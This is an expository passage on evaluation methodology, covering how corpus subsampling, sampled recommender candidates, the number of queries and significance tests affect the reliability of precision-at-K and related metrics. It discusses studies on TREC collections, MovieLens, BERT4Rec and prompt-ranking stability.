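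The added pages had no relevance judgements and counted as irrelevant, so some of the neural models' losses might not have been real. But the search agents' answers also became less accurate, which suggests that most of the losses were real. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the search tool, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11%, and Search-R1's fell from 10.36% to 8.33%. If many of the new pages had contained useful evidence, the agents should have been able to use it.

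### Subsets that keep the strongest competitors

Neural retrieval is slow on large collections, so researchers often have to use a reduced one and decide which documents to keep. *Corpus Subsampling*, by Fröbe, Parry and colleagues, cites an estimate that even an efficient neural model would need 71 days on one graphics processor to index half of ClueWeb09, a collection of a billion web pages.

P@K depends only on a system's first K results. If a subset of the collection contains all K and the system scores each document independently, those documents still rank first, because only lower-ranked documents have been removed. P@K is then the same on the subset as on the full collection. Even a very small subset therefore preserves the order of the systems if it contains the first K results of each one.

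In the earlier example, system A leads system B on P@10 among 14,100 items, but B leads on a random sample of 3,000. Both systems would keep their original scores on a different set of 3,000 items that included the first ten results of each. For one query, those results are at most 20 items, so the other 2,980 or more could be chosen freely.

A random sample loses most of these items. Türkmen and colleagues gave each document an 18% chance of being kept, so on average fewer than two of a system's original top ten would remain. Documents from much further down the ranking filled the other places in the top ten.

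Keeping all the relevant documents and adding random ones does not solve the problem. Fröbe and colleagues point out that random documents from a large collection are "easy negatives" that systems are unlikely to retrieve. On average, the judged pool for one year's queries contained only 9,303 of ClueWeb09's billion pages. If an evaluator adds 10,000 random pages, on average only about 0.09 of them will come from that pool. The added pages then rarely outrank the relevant documents, so scores are too high.

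Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) kept difficult documents instead when they built *MMTEB*, a large benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers. For each query, they ranked the documents with BM25 and two neural models and kept the top 250. They also limited each dataset to 1,000 queries. These two steps reduced the largest datasets from more than 5 million documents to at most 250,000.

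In their initial tests, absolute scores barely changed and the relative rankings of representative models stayed the same. They also report a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between model rankings on the reduced and original versions of their English benchmark. Like Kendall's tau, this measure is 1 for identical rankings. The 0.97 figure covers every type of task in the benchmark, including classification and clustering, so it is weaker evidence about retrieval than the initial tests are.

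These results might also be worse for a model unrelated to the ones that selected the documents. Two of the three selecting models belong to the E5 family, and the models in the 0.97 comparison included others from that family. Related models probably retrieve many of the same documents. Agreement at shallow cutoffs is almost guaranteed for the selecting models.

### Testing a subset on systems that did not choose it

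Fröbe and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They used nine TREC tasks for which many research groups had already submitted results, covering four collections. For each query, they combined the top 100 or top 1,000 documents from every submitted system into a reduced collection. They compared this approach with shallower pools, BM25's top 1,000, and subsets that mixed relevant and random documents.

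The table gives the number of documents in some of these subsets, averaged over the tasks on each collection.

| Documents kept | ClueWeb09 (1 billion) | MS MARCO (8.8 million) | Disks 4/5 (about 0.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's top 10 | 9,303 | 15,864 | 27,239 |
| Each system's top 50 | 40,520 | 74,388 | 98,653 |
| Each system's top 100 | 77,013 | 143,083 | 160,825 |
| Each system's top 1,000 | 629,140 | 983,765 | 449,371 |
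| BM25's top 1,000 | 48,091 | 46,392 | 165,165 |

To imitate a newcomer, they removed one group at a time. They deleted documents that only this group had retrieved from the reduced collection, and discarded the relevance judgements for documents that only this group had placed in its top ten. They then scored the group's systems on what remained and compared the scores and rankings with those from the complete collection and full judgements. They also left out the weakest quarter of the systems because these might have contained errors. This makes the test somewhat harder, since very weak systems are easy to rank correctly.

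They conclude that evaluation becomes reliable when the subset contains the top 100 to top 1,000 results of the pooled systems. Their metric was NDCG over the first ten results, so these depths are 10 to 100 times the cutoff. The extra depth is unnecessary for evaluating the pooled systems, but it helps with a new system, because a document in the new system's top ten may be at rank 80 or 600 in a pooled system's results.

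The evidence is stronger for some collections than for others. The top 1,000 results cover only 0.06% of ClueWeb09, so a correct ranking there is hard to get. On Disks 4/5 they cover about 85% of the documents, so a wrong ranking is unlikely.

Türkmen and colleagues sampled the same collection, Disks 4/5. Keeping each system's top 50 gives 98,653 documents, almost the same number as in their random samples. With that subset, P@10 would not change for any independent scorer that had contributed its results, whereas random sampling reversed more than a third of the pairs. The size of a reduced collection is therefore a poor guide to whether it will preserve a ranking by P@10.

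A system unlike those used to select the subset can receive too high a score. Suppose its top ten on the full collection contains four relevant documents and six irrelevant ones, including three that none of the selecting systems retrieved. The subset lacks those three, so the documents at ranks 11, 12 and 13 move into the top ten. If one of them is relevant, P@10 rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A selecting system gets no such benefit, because the subset still contains all the irrelevant documents it retrieved. The system that wasn't used for selection could therefore rank above a slightly better one that was.

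If the three missing documents were relevant, the newcomer would be at a disadvantage instead, because it would get no credit for finding documents that all the other systems missed. This risk is greatest when the systems used to select the documents are similar. Fröbe and colleagues note that a subset chosen by BM25 alone contains only documents that share words with the query. It may omit relevant documents that express the same idea in other words, and so favour some types of system over others.

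Deeper pools reduce both risks and make it possible to check for the first. If a new model's P@10 falls when the pool grows from the top 100 to the top 1,000, the smaller subset left out irrelevant documents that the model ranks in its top 10.

Pooling is also a problem for systems that use word counts, because a pooled subset contains an unusually high share of documents about the queries, which makes the query words look more common than they are. The original *BrowseComp-Plus* corpus had a similar bias, and BM25 scored only about half as high on it as it did after Chen and colleagues added ordinary web pages. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the word counts from the full collection, which takes much less computation than running a neural model on it.

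## Experiments that rank against a random sample of candidates

Researchers often test a recommender by hiding one item that a user chose, mixing it with about 100 random items from the catalogue, and checking whether the recommender ranks the hidden item in the top ten. This shrinks the set of candidates without keeping the strongest competitors. In theory, a metric computed this way can put two recommenders in the wrong order no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the sampling. Experiments on trained models show how often this happens in practice.

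Sampling candidates began as a way to save computing time. Researchers used to test recommenders on how well they predicted ratings. Hidasi and Czapp explain in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) that testing rating predictions takes only a few scores per test case, while a ranking metric needs a score for every item in the catalogue. In 2008, Yehuda Koren proposed ranking relevant items against 1,000 random ones instead of the whole catalogue. Cañamares and Castells note in *On Target Item Sampling in Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2020) that he chose this number for convenience.

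*A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation Models* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) traces the smaller sample of 100 to a study of film ratings and Pinterest data. Other researchers copied the number, and Rendle lists studies that used it for catalogues of anywhere from 4,000 to 2 million items. By the approximation given earlier, a cutoff of 10 in the sampled ranking corresponds to the top 380 items in the smallest of these catalogues and the top 190,000 in the largest.

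### Three film recommenders in reverse order

Krichene and Rendle tested the method on MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings from 6,040 users. They hid each user's most recently rated film and ranked it against 100 random films. Recommender X used matrix factorization, which describes each user and film by a short list of numbers and scores a pair by how well their lists match. Recommenders Y and Z were two versions of a method that recommends films similar to those the user has already rated.

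On the full catalogue, Z beat Y and Y beat X on recall at 10, NDCG at 10 and AP. With 100 sampled films, the order on recall was reversed. X also came first on NDCG and AP, although Z stayed ahead of Y. Only AUC kept its full-catalogue order. The results varied little over 100 repetitions of the sampling, so the reversals were systematic.

In the full ranking, Z put the most hidden films in the top ten, but it also put more than 1,600 of them in the lowest group of ranks. X put 2,310 in the top 100 and fewer than 300 in the bottom half. With about 3,700 films in the catalogue, a hidden film will usually make the sampled top ten if it is among the first 350 or so in the full ranking. Avoiding very bad ranks therefore raised X's sampled recall. The sampled metrics put X and Y in the right order only when the sample contained more than 1,000 films, about a third of the catalogue.

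### Neural recommenders

Dallmann and colleagues ran a similar test on four neural networks that predict a user's next item from the previous ones. GRU and NARM are recurrent networks, which read the history one item at a time. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They measured recall at 10 with 100 sampled items, drawn either uniformly or in proportion to each item's popularity, and averaged the results over 20 draws.

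| Dataset | Items | Best model, full catalogue | Best model, uniform sample | Best model, popularity sample | Kendall's tau, uniform | Kendall's tau, popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 54,542 | SASRec | BERT4Rec | BERT4Rec | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Amazon Games | 23,464 | NARM | BERT4Rec | BERT4Rec | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MovieLens 1M | 3,416 | GRU | SASRec | BERT4Rec | 0.33 | −0.67 |
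| MovieLens 20M | 26,729 | BERT4Rec | SASRec | BERT4Rec | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Steam | 13,046 | BERT4Rec | BERT4Rec | BERT4Rec | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Each tau value measures how closely a sampled ranking agrees with the full one. Across the five datasets, uniform sampling reversed 10 of the 30 pairs of models and popularity sampling reversed 14. Ordering the models at random would reverse 15 on average.

The BERT4Rec paper used popularity sampling and reported that the model beat the others it was tested against. Dallmann and colleagues reproduced its lead with the same kind of sampling, but on the full catalogue BERT4Rec came last on two of the five datasets.

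Chance probably does not explain the largest reversals. On MovieLens 1M, GRU beat BERT4Rec by 0.064 on the full catalogue and lost by 0.035 with popularity sampling. With 6,040 users, the standard errors of these gaps are at most about 0.008 and 0.011. Luck in training cannot explain the reversal either, because both evaluations used the same trained models. BERT4Rec might still do better on the full catalogue with different settings, since Dallmann and colleagues took its settings from the original paper.

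The effect of a larger sample depended on the dataset. The model ranking hardly changed with sample size on Amazon Games, but on Amazon Beauty it was still changing when the sample contained almost half the catalogue. Dallmann and colleagues found no property of the datasets that explained the difference, and could not name a safe sample size.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*, found better agreement between sampled and full evaluations. They compared eight methods, from a popularity list to graph neural networks, in 23 Amazon product categories. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs of methods changed order between the two evaluations, averaged over the categories.

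| Metric | 10 uniform samples | 50 uniform | 100 uniform | 10 popularity samples | 50 popularity | 100 popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P@10 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Recall at 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| AP | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| AUC | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The AUC row can serve as a control because uniform sampling doesn't change the expected AUC. The 1.6 reversals in AUC with 100 samples must therefore come from noise or from other differences between the runs. P@10 had only 0.8 more reversals, so for these methods, most of the disagreement under uniform sampling may not have come from the bias that Rendle described.

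Dallmann and colleagues may have found so many more reversals because they compared four strong models. A popularity list and a neural network probably differ enough for even a distorted metric to order them correctly. Comparing strong models is closer to what researchers do when they want to show that a new model beats the best existing ones.

### Sampling popular items more often

In Zhao and colleagues' study, popularity sampling caused more reversals than uniform sampling on every metric, including AUC, and more than twice as many with 100 samples. Popularity sampling is meant to make the test harder and more realistic, since recommenders tend to rank popular items highly.

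Popularity sampling changes what the rank measures. Under uniform sampling, the chance that a sampled item outranks the hidden item depends only on how many items rank above the hidden one, but under popularity sampling it also depends on how popular those items are.

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 items, and the 100 most popular account for half of all purchases. Two recommenders both rank the hidden item 51st, but the first places 50 of the popular items above it and the second places 50 less popular items there. If an experiment samples 100 candidates in proportion to their popularity, about 25 will outrank the hidden item in the first case and about 3 in the second. The hidden item will almost always miss the sampled top ten with the first recommender and almost always reach it with the second, although its exact rank is the same in both.

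This might be desirable. *Don't recommend the obvious* (Pellegrini, Zhao and Murray) argues that popularity-sampled metrics suit recommenders better than standard ones, because a user's most probable next items often include items popular with everyone, and a shop may gain little by recommending those. But this is an argument for a different goal, and it doesn't justify treating the result as an estimate of P@10 on the full catalogue.

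Popularity sampling can agree better with the full ranking than uniform sampling does, depending on the dataset. *Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Liu, 2025) compared 52 recommendation algorithms on three datasets. Uniform sampling agreed better with the full ranking on two sets of MovieLens ratings, but popularity sampling agreed better on Amazon book ratings.

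### Crossings that move up the list

Hidasi and Czapp plotted recall against the cutoff for pairs of models, first on the full catalogue and then on smaller and smaller samples of it. Many of the curves crossed, and the crossings moved to lower cutoffs as the sample shrank. A crossing too far down the full list for anyone to see could end up inside the sampled top 20.

On Coveo, a dataset of online shopping sessions covering 10,868 items, model A's recall at 20 was 8.1% higher than model B's on the full catalogue but 4.7% lower with 100 sampled items. The top 20 in the sampled ranking corresponds to about the top 2,100 in the full ranking, a fifth of the catalogue.

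The effect was larger on Rees46, another shopping dataset, with 172,756 items. One model led another by 49.5% on recall at 1 but trailed it by 1.6% when the candidates were sampled. In a catalogue of that size, even sampled recall at 1 corresponds to full recall at about 860. On a third shopping dataset, Retailrocket, sampling kept the order the same but shrank a 14.3% lead in recall at 20 to 1.5%, which a researcher could easily dismiss as unimportant.

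Hidasi and Czapp also tested whether a better choice of competitors would solve the problem. They compared eight ways of choosing 100 items, including the 100 most popular and the 100 most similar to the hidden item. Popular items were harder to beat than uniform samples, but still too easy to beat for the results to show the hidden item's true rank. Even the most similar items were not consistently hard to beat, and finding them takes at least as much computing as a full ranking.

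### Correcting the sampled rank

Uniform sampling affects ranks in a known way, so an evaluator can try to undo the effect. Krichene and Rendle's simplest correction scales the sampled rank up to the full catalogue of n items, where m is the number of sampled items:

**Estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / m**

The evaluator then applies the metric to the estimated rank. With 10,001 items and 100 samples, sampled ranks of 1, 2 and 3 become estimated ranks of 1, 101 and 201, so only a sampled rank of 1 counts toward recall at 10.

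This is enough to correct the ranking in the earlier example, which has a catalogue of that size. Uncorrected sampled recall is 0.20 for recommender A and 0.97 for B, which wrongly places B first. After correction, the values are 0.19 for A and 0.006 for B, close to the exact values of 0.20 and 0.

The estimated rank is correct on average, but a metric computed from it usually isn't, because most metrics are not linear in rank. Krichene and Rendle's second correction therefore estimates the metric directly. It assigns a value to each possible sampled rank so that, for an item at any given true rank, the average assigned value is close to the exact metric's value.

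A close match requires credits that swing up and down between neighbouring sampled ranks, and these make the result noisy. The correction balances the two problems by minimising this quantity, summed over all true ranks:

**Bias² + γ × variance**

The evaluator chooses γ, and a smaller value reduces the bias but increases the noise. This is acceptable with many users because the noise averages out. In the film experiment, a γ of 0.1 put X and Y in the right order with fewer than 60 samples, compared with more than 1,000 without correction. When Krichene and Rendle repeated the test 100 times with 100 samples, this correction ordered each pair of recommenders correctly more than 90% of the time, except Y and Z on AP. The simple rank correction was less accurate but still beat uncorrected sampling in every comparison. These results come from only three recommenders on one dataset.

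*Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* removes the need to choose γ by hand. Its estimator minimises an upper bound on the expected squared error. In this bound, the variance is divided by the number of users, so the estimator puts more weight on reducing bias when there are more users.

Both estimators also depend on how common each true rank is. Krichene and Rendle assumed that all ranks were equally common, which is unrealistic for a good recommender. The newer estimator uses a method from Jin and colleagues (2021) that infers the distribution from the sampled ranks. It starts with a guess at the share of users whose hidden item is at each true rank. For each user, it calculates the probability of each true rank, given the sampled rank and the current guess. The average of these probabilities over all users becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the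 guess barely changes. Any metric can then be calculated from the final distribution. For example, recall at 10 is the total share of users whose hidden item is at ranks 1 to 10.

### What no correction can recover

These estimators are inaccurate when K is small because sampling gives almost the same results for neighbouring ranks near the top. With 10,001 items and 100 samples, an item at rank 10 comes first in 91.4% of samples and an item at rank 11 comes first in 90.5%. Exact recall at 10 gives full credit for rank 10 and none for rank 11, so an estimator has to base a large difference in credit on a tiny difference in the data.

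Adding users reduces the noise but can't recover all the information lost by sampling. Suppose one recommender always puts the relevant item at rank 2, while another puts it at rank 1 for half of the users and rank 3 for the other half. With one sampled item per user, both produce the same distribution of sampled ranks. Their exact recall at 1 is 0 and 0.5, respectively, but no formula applied to the sampled ranks can distinguish them.

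Larger samples have the same problem. A sample of 100 items gives only 101 possible sampled ranks, and the frequencies of those 101 ranks cannot determine the shares of 10,001 true ranks. Any estimate of those shares also has to rely on assumptions, such as which distributions of true ranks are plausible.

Getting this information requires scoring more items. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* proposes doing so only for users whose hidden item ranks first in the initial sample. The evaluator keeps doubling such a user's sample until another item outranks the hidden one or the sample reaches a set limit. The paper reports much better accuracy than with a fixed sample of similar average size.

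Sampling saves less work when the recommender is better. If the hidden item is at rank 5 of 10,001, only four items can outrank it, and finding one of them takes about 2,000 random draws on average. The users whose hidden item ranks in the top 10, who determine recall at 10, therefore need the most draws.

### The case for sampling

Most of these experiments treat the full ranking as the correct answer. Cañamares and Castells dispute this, because recommendation datasets contain ratings for only a small share of possible user-item pairs. A full ranking counts every unrated item as irrelevant, including items the user would have liked but never came across.

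Cañamares and Castells tested this on Yahoo! R3, a set of music ratings from 5,400 users for 1,000 tracks. Unusually, it contains both the ratings users chose to give and each user's ratings of ten tracks picked at random. The random ratings allow an unbiased comparison of recommenders. Cañamares and Castells ranked eight systems using the ratings users chose to give, varying the number of unrated tracks among the candidates from none to all, and compared each result with the unbiased ranking.

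Agreement with what users like peaked between the extremes, at 100 unrated tracks for P@10 and recall at 10, and at 20 for NDCG at 10. A sampled evaluation can therefore be closer to users' preferences than a full one.

However, eight systems make only 28 pairs, so a single reversal changes Kendall's tau by 0.07, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Also, 100 tracks are a tenth of this catalogue but would be only 0.01% of a catalogue of a million. Sampling does not supply the missing judgments, because sampled tracks without ratings still count as irrelevant. Cañamares and Castells point out that an evaluator can simply use random ratings where they exist.

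They also argue that an intermediate number of unrated items should separate the recommenders best. If the number grew without limit, relevant items would almost never reach the top ten, and all recommenders would score near zero. With very few candidates, every recommender's top ten would contain nearly the same items, so their scores would also be nearly tied.

Liu's results support this. Rankings with 100 or fewer sampled candidates had the fewest ties in about 81% of cases. Small samples also gave more stable rankings when Liu removed test ratings according to the items' popularity, to imitate the bias in real data. Rankings from only 50 or 100 sampled candidates could agree closely with the full ranking if the type of sampling suited the dataset.

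The last finding is hard to use because an evaluator would need the full ranking to know which type of sampling suits a new dataset. Fewer ties are also not always an improvement. In Krichene and Rendle's experiment, sampled recall clearly separated X from Z but put them in the opposite order to the full ranking.

### Cost and current practice

In 2025, five years after Krichene and Rendle warned about sampled metrics, Liu described them as standard practice, and expects them to become harder to avoid as datasets grow. Hidasi and Czapp consider them unnecessary for public datasets. Their full evaluation on Rees46 ranked all 172,756 items 887,369 times and took 205 seconds on one graphics processor. Some models score items too slowly for full evaluation, and commercial catalogues can be far larger than Rees46.

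When a full evaluation is too slow, Hidasi and Czapp recommend sampling the users or test cases and ranking the whole catalogue for each one. At the speed they report, evaluating 50,000 randomly chosen test cases from Rees46 would take about 12 seconds, and the resulting recall would have a standard error of at most about 0.002 relative to the full evaluation. Sampling test cases can still reverse the order of close models by chance, but it does not do so systematically, because it leaves the expected scores unchanged.

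## Experiments that vary the number of queries

Sampling queries is safer than sampling items because the errors it causes shrink at a predictable rate. Let d be the true gap between two systems in average P@K, meaning the gap over all the queries they might ever receive, and let s be the standard deviation of that gap from query to query. The average gap over q random queries has a standard error of s/√q. If this average is roughly normal, the worse system comes out ahead with probability

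**Φ(−d√q / s)**

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table assumes a true gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Both values are only illustrative.

| Queries | Standard error | Worse system ahead | Two sets of this size disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.050 | 34% | 45% |
| 50 | 0.035 | 29% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 21% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.011 | 4% | 7% |
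| 2,000 | 0.006 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The last column is closer to what experiments measure. Nobody knows the true gap between two systems, so experimenters check whether two sets of queries rank them in the same order. If each set has a probability p of putting the worse system ahead, the two sets disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is nearly double p when p is small.

The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Keeping the risk of a wrong order at 5% takes about 420 queries for a gap of 0.02 but only 17 for a gap of 0.1. No single number is right for every gap and every metric, which helps to explain why advice has varied so much. In 1976, Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen considered fewer than 75 queries of little use and thought that some experiments needed 1,000, according to *A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009). Buckley and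 Voorhees supported a minimum of 25 and preferred 50 in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (2000). Later estimates listed in *Fewer Topics?* (Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues) run from about 150 to several hundred.

### Why precision at K is noisy

P@10 gives each query one of only 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so two similar systems often tie on a query. If each of a system's first ten results independently has a 40% chance of being relevant, this randomness alone gives P@10 a standard deviation of 0.15 on a single query. The difference between two such systems' scores has a standard deviation of 0.22 if they return different items. For P@100, with the same 40% chance, the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.07.

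P@10 also does not depend on the order of the first ten results or on any result below them. Suppose a query has eight relevant items. System X puts four of them at ranks 1 to 4 and the rest at ranks 11 to 14. System Y puts four at ranks 7 to 10 and the rest at ranks 101 to 104. Both have a P@10 of 0.4, but X has an AP of 0.76 and Y has an AP of 0.17. If X is generally the better system, this query gives evidence of that when scored with AP but not with P@10.

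### Counting the reversals

In 1998, Zobel applied the swap method to one TREC evaluation, checking whether the winner on one half of the queries also won on the other half. P@10 and P@100 predicted the winner less well than a version of average precision did, but he considered the differences too small to be a concern.

Buckley and Voorhees reached a firmer conclusion with a different design. They used 50 information needs, each worded in 21 ways, which gave 21 sets of 50 queries. For each pair of retrieval methods, they counted how many sets favoured each method and treated the majority's choice as correct. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so the 21 sets produced 756 decisions. Slides about the experiment by Gultekin, Golge and colleagues show that 16 of the 756 decisions went against the majority when the metric was AP, an error rate of 2.1%.

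Buckley and Voorhees found that P@30 had about twice the average error rate of AP. P@10 and P@1 were the least stable metrics. They counted two scores as tied if the difference was below a chosen margin. A wider margin produces fewer errors but more ties, and they judged that AP balanced the two best. They advised anyone using P@10 to have many more than 50 queries, or to require a very large difference before calling one method better.

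All 21 sets expressed the same 50 needs, so this experiment mainly shows the effect of wording. New needs would probably cause more reversals. Voorhees and Buckley tested this by comparing sets with different needs, as Zobel had, on a wide range of TREC collections. A collection with 50 queries can be split into two separate sets of only 25 each, so they measured error rates up to that size and extrapolated beyond it. The rates were higher than they had expected, and P@10 again predicted winners less accurately than AP.

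Zobel may have been less worried because he combined the metrics with a significance test, while Voorhees and Buckley did not. A significance test removes most of the close pairs, which reverse most often. The metrics' error rates then look more alike, but a noisier metric leaves more pairs undecided.

*Evaluation Effort, Reliability and Reusability in XML* also found that early-precision metrics make more errors when there are few queries, this time in searches within structured documents. But the finding did not hold on a TREC web collection from 2003 with few relevant documents per query, where Soboroff found that P@10 was noticeably more stable than AP and R-precision. AP can change a lot in such a collection. If a query has two relevant documents and the first moves from rank 2 to rank 1, AP rises by 0.25 and P@10 stays the same.

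A low reversal rate does not prove that a metric is useful, since a metric that scored systems by the length of their names would never reverse a pair. A more informative test is how well a metric predicts the result an evaluator cares about. Webber, Moffat and colleagues (2008) applied this test to P@10 in *Precision-at-ten considered redundant*. They found that complex metrics such as AP and discounted cumulative gain predict a system's P@10 on other queries at least as well as P@10 itself does.

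This is possible because AP measures something slightly different from P@10 but with less noise. AP's advantage must disappear as queries are added, since average P@10 over enough queries almost perfectly predicts average P@10 on other queries. Adding queries would also not reconcile metrics that favour different systems, as P@10 and NDCG without a cutoff do in the earlier normal example with 100,000 items.

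### Many queries with few judgements each

Comparing metrics on the same number of queries puts P@10 at a disadvantage, because it needs far fewer relevance judgements per query. Sanderson and Zobel (2005) analysed nine years of TREC data and found that P@10 took only 11% to 14% of the judging effort needed for AP. Judging the top 100 results of each system for 50 queries would therefore take as much effort as judging the top 10 for between 357 and 454 queries. They concluded that P@10 is far more stable than AP for the same effort.

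The formula for chance reversals shows how large this advantage can be. Going from 50 queries to 400 divides the standard error by 2.8. Suppose AP puts two systems in the wrong order 10% of the time with 50 queries, and P@10 does so 20% of the time. With 400 queries, the rate for P@10 falls to about 1%. AP with 50 queries would be the better choice than P@10 with 400 only if the per-query noise, relative to the gap between the systems, were at least 2.8 times as large for P@10 as for AP.

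Sanderson and Zobel estimate that the shallow approach also finds 1.7 to 3.6 times as many relevant documents in total, because top results are the most likely to be relevant. The calculation leaves out the work of writing and understanding each new query, which is small if the queries come from a search log but larger if an expert has to write them. It also covers only systems whose results the assessors have judged.

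Web search companies have used the largest query sets. Researchers at Yahoo described an internal collection with more than 16,000 queries, judged to a depth of five. With a standard deviation of 0.25, that many queries give a standard error of 0.002, so a gap of 0.02 is ten standard errors. Chance reversals are very rare at this scale, and almost all remaining reversals between small and large collections are systematic.

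### Precision's browsing model and standard P@10

*A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (Chen and Sakai, 2023) compared metrics by splitting queries into random halves 1,000 times and computing Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two halves. It used two datasets, one with 80 queries and 39 sets of search results, and the other with 43 queries and 38 sets.

Their framework separates a metric into a browsing model, which describes how far down the list a user reads, and an aggregation, which describes how the user values what they have read. In the browsing model for P@10, the user reads exactly ten results. Standard P@10 then averages the relevance of those ten results, but the same browsing model also allows other aggregations.

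| Metric | Average tau, 80 queries | Average tau, 43 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard P@10: average relevance of the ten results | 0.755 | 0.643 |
| Average of the best result and the tenth result | 0.641 | 0.430 |
| Best result only | 0.600 | 0.490 |
| Tenth result only | 0.552 | 0.276 |
| Discounted cumulative gain at 10 | 0.763 | 0.644 |
| AP | 0.753 | 0.691 |

Only the three nonstandard variants had poor results. The worst of them uses only the relevance of the item at rank 10, so its large variation between sets of queries is expected. Standard P@10 was about as consistent as AP on the larger set of queries and somewhat less consistent on the smaller one.

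P@10 did better here than in Buckley and Voorhees, perhaps partly because the documents had four grades of relevance. P@10 was then the average grade of the first ten results and could take 31 values per query instead of 11. These queries also had more than 150 relevant documents on average, so the ceiling on P@10 was seldom a problem.

Chen and Sakai also measured discriminative power, which is how readily a metric finds statistically significant differences between systems. Standard P@10 did well here too, and the variant that uses only the tenth result again came last among the precision variants. The 39 sets of results form 741 pairs, so testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about 37 false positives on average if all the systems were equally good. To avoid this, they used a test that limits the chance of any false positive among all the pairs to 5%.

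### Unrepresentative queries

The formula for chance reversals assumes a random sample of queries. Roitero and colleagues examined other ways of selecting them. Using AP or a close variant, they ranked systems on subsets of four TREC query sets, the largest with 1,153 queries, and compared each ranking with the one from the full set.

In earlier work that Roitero and colleagues describe, the system ranking from the best six of 50 queries had a tau above 0.8 with the ranking from all 50, while an average subset needed 22 queries to reach that level. These figures overstate how well a subset would predict results on new queries, because the subset is part of the full set it is compared with. An evaluator also cannot identify the best six queries without first testing systems on all 50.

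The same search method can look for the worst subsets. On a set of 249 queries, it found 50 that gave a tau of −0.31 and 100 that gave a tau of 0.03. On the set of 1,153, it found 250 queries with a tau of −0.68, and even a subset of about 500 could produce a ranking unrelated to the full one. The best and worst subsets of 100 queries had about 40 queries in common, so replacing the other 60 was enough to eliminate nearly perfect agreement with the full ranking.

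Subsets this extreme are exceptionally rare among random samples, but milder cases are less rare. Among random samples of 45 queries from the set of 249, the worst 1% had an average tau below 0.6. In the largest set, the worst subsets contained much harder queries than the best ones (average score 0.049 versus 0.148). An evaluator who collects only difficult queries, instead of sampling at random, could therefore get a misleading ranking from a sample that seems large enough.

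### Ranking prompts for language models

Chance can also reverse the rankings of prompts, the instructions given to a language model. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). They tested the prompts on three small open-weight models from 2024. For each subset size of 50, 100 and 200 questions, they drew five random subsets and compared the prompt rankings from every pair.

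The experiment measured accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Like P@1, accuracy scores each question 0 or 1, but the model gives one answer instead of ranking a collection. The experiment is therefore evidence about noise from small samples, not about P@K itself.

| Model | Benchmark | Tau, 50 questions | Tau, 100 | Tau, 200 | Pairs of subsets with the same best prompt, 200 questions |
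|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0 of 10 |
| Phi | GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2 of 10 |
| Phi | MMLU | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen | MMLU | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1 of 10 |

Tau rose with the number of questions in every row, as the formula predicts, but the best prompt still changed most of the time. For Mistral on MMLU, each of the five subsets of 200 questions had a different best prompt. Du and colleagues explain that the bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones had nearly equal scores. Tau can therefore be fairly high even when the choice of best prompt is unreliable, and someone picking a prompt usually cares only about the best one.

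Du and colleagues propose a more cautious way to choose a prompt. They subtract a penalty from each prompt's average accuracy, with a larger penalty if its accuracy varies more between subsets. They tested the chosen prompt on a subset they had left out. Over the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and size, this method did better than picking the highest average in six cases, worse in four and the same in eight. This is weak support for the method, and testing the leading prompts on more questions would be a more direct remedy.

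### Significance tests and confidence intervals

A paired test uses the gap between two systems on each query. If the average gap over q queries is m and the gaps have a standard deviation of s, the paired t-test computes

**t = m / (s/√q)**

and a 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about m ± 1.96 × s/√q. Suppose one system leads another by 0.05 on P@10, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 50 queries, t is 1.4 and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12, so the other system could be better. With 500 queries, t is 4.5 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.07.

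Testing two systems on the same queries helps because some queries are hard for every system. If each system's P@10 has a standard deviation of 0.30 over queries and the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.65, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.25. Testing them on separate sets of queries would raise this to 0.42, and each system would need nearly three times as many queries for the same certainty.

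A significance test can easily miss a small real difference. If the true gap is 0.02 and the per-query differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the better system has a significant lead in about 8% of experiments with 50 queries and 43% of those with 500. For an 80% chance of a significant lead, an experiment needs about 1,230 queries. With 50 queries, an observed gap is significant only if it is at least about 0.07, more than three times the true gap, so significant differences in small experiments tend to be larger than the true ones.

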